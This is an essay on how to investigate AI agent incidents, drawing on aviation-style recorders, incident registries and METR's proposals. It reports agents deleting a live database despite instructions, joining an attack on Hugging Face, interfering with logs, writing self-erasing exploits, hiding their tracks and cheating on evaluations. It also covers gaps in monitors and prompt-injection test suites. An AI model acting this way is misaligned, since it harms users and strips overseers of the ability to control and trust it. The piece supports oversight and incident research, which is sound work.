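Several of these features would work for AI. A separate log that the agent can't alter can serve as the protected recorder. A public investigator can have the power to demand the log, and a statute can keep the investigator's conclusions out of court. Legal experts Arnold and Llerena want a federal body of this kind that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. They point out in Common Dreams that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical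 facts of the Hugging Face incident.

The comparison with aviation also fails in other ways. An airliner crash is obvious, while a wrong refusal by a recruitment agent looks like any other refusal. Authorities can calculate accidents per million departures because they count flights, but nobody counts every agent run worldwide. A provider can also replace a model overnight, whereas wreckage remains after a crash. Pilots rarely alter flight recorder data, but METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that the agents in OpenAI's test tried to interfere with logs. METR now argues that tools for observing agents need the protection given to security-critical infrastructure.

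Investigators of AI failures have a large advantage because they can run the same model again hundreds of times. An aviation rule adapted to AI should therefore require keeping a runnable copy of the model along with the log.

### What incident collections can show

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a public catalogue, of the same name, of failures and security flaws involving AI agents. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates, which left 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. In 336 of them a generative AI system itself acted, and 81 of those (24%) involved harm to a real party. In one of those cases, from July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, counts as a demonstration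 because nobody documented harm to a customer.

The 24% mostly reflects how events become public. In the full catalogue, the proportions are:

| How the event came to light | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw or threat disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

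If security researchers published twice as many flaws next year, the share of records with real harm would fall even if agents did just as much damage. Leaving out the website that supplied the most records raises the share from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The share is also higher for fully autonomous systems (54%) than for assistants (8%), but the assistant records are largely flaws that researchers found before anyone was hurt, so the difference doesn't show that autonomy causes harm.

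The registry can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it includes only disclosed failures and nobody knows how many times the agents ran without incident. Suppose one vendor has ten known failures in a million decisions and another has two in 10,000. The second vendor's agents fail 20 times as often, even though the first vendor has five times as many entries in a registry.

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every InjecAgent test involves an attacker who hides instructions in what the agent reads, but 92 of the failures in the registry involved no attacker. A developer who relied only on InjecAgent would not test for a Replit-style deletion. The public record contains little about causes, because 390 of the 487 records come from sources with no information on how the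 agent's safeguards performed. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

News-based collections need more care. The OECD's monitor groups news articles and adds machine-written summaries. One entry, OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), describes actual break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, but explains its label by citing the article's focus on potential dangers and regulation. Headlines can also blame the wrong party. According to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one headline reported that an agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. AI agents checked that project's records against primary sources, corrected 76 and found two that the sources contradicted.

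METR had better access for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. The report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR (2026) rates each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to avoid detection. In one case, an agent wrote an exploit that would erase itself after running, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the advocacy newsletter secureainow.

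The 44 incidents have no denominator either, and the agents that hid their tracks best are the least likely to be among them. The newsletter also cites a METR figure that 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. This is a true rate because somebody counted the successful runs, but it applies only to those tasks. Painter's testimony lets us calculate similar rates for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in that evaluation, so about 12% joined the message board and 7% took part in the attack. Those percentages come from one test with many impossible tasks, so they are weak evidence of how agents behave when working for customers.

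The known incidents are also an undercount. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two reported cases, and that Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. OpenAI's account of the agents' activity began in May 2026, but the research lab Transluce later used public traces to find activity from March, and possibly from November 2025.

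Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in Fortune that the public knows about the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is slightly overstated for OpenAI, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public. But their point holds for failures that stay inside a company, where there is no victim to report them.

### Who should investigate?

On 28 July 2026 METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. Investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also look for the root cause, such as training runs that rewarded the behaviour, and check whether the developer's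 planned fix addresses it.

This requires much more access than the Hugging Face investigators had. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, it suggests ablation tests, in which the developer removes part of the training data and measures how the behaviour changes. Such tests could have checked OpenAI's claims about training's role in the attack.

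The companies have accepted part of the idea. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", with access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

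In November OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) lists the limits on their work. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. An assessor under these terms may still find serious faults, but it can't show that the material it didn't see contained nothing worse.

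Several bills in Congress would impose legal duties on AI companies instead of relying on their goodwill. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that takes risky actions its developer didn't intend. Another House bill would require security audits by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce (both bills are described in Henrys, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*). Shutting a model down stops the harm, but doesn't preserve evidence or explain the failure unless the order also requires the company to keep the model and its logs. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, wants mandatory reports of incidents and containment failures. He complains that such reporting is still voluntary (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI’s bots went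 rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*), which is true under federal law but not under California's. The Senate hearing of 30 September ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

### Cost, secrecy and the fear of disclosure

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Hiring may constrain it more than money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its chief executive says it has struggled to hire enough researchers (Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). It proposes reserving the deepest investigations for the worst incidents and starting with narrower ones that establish the basic facts. That seems workable, provided the developer doesn't decide alone which incidents are the worst.

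Companies also worry about trade secrets, and outside investigators can become targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one involving a stolen key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Developers can protect information by redacting logs and limiting access to their own premises. The law can also keep reports confidential, as California does by exempting incident reports from its public-records law. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing narrative text with standard categories, each broad enough to include many reports, but this also removes details that other developers need to avoid the same failure. A full confidential report and a shorter public one would better protect sensitive information while helping other developers learn from the failure.

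The most serious objection is that harsh consequences may discourage companies from looking for failures. A developer that monitors every training run will find more incidents than one that monitors a fifth of them, so it will have more to report and be sued over. Senator Josh Hawley wants AI developers to pay for the damage their products cause, as other manufacturers do, while aviation's protection for honest reports depends on limiting punishment. Liability and protection for honest reports are compatible if the law treats the harm and the report separately. A company can owe compensation for a break-in whether or not it reported the incident, and face an additional penalty for hiding it or destroying the log.

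Early reporting is also less risky for a company if it doesn't have to commit itself before it knows the facts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* proposes an initial report, follow-ups and a final report under one reference number, with each entry in the initial report marked as known, estimated or unknown. On 21 July, OpenAI could have marked its agents' attack on Hugging Face as known and their motive as unknown.
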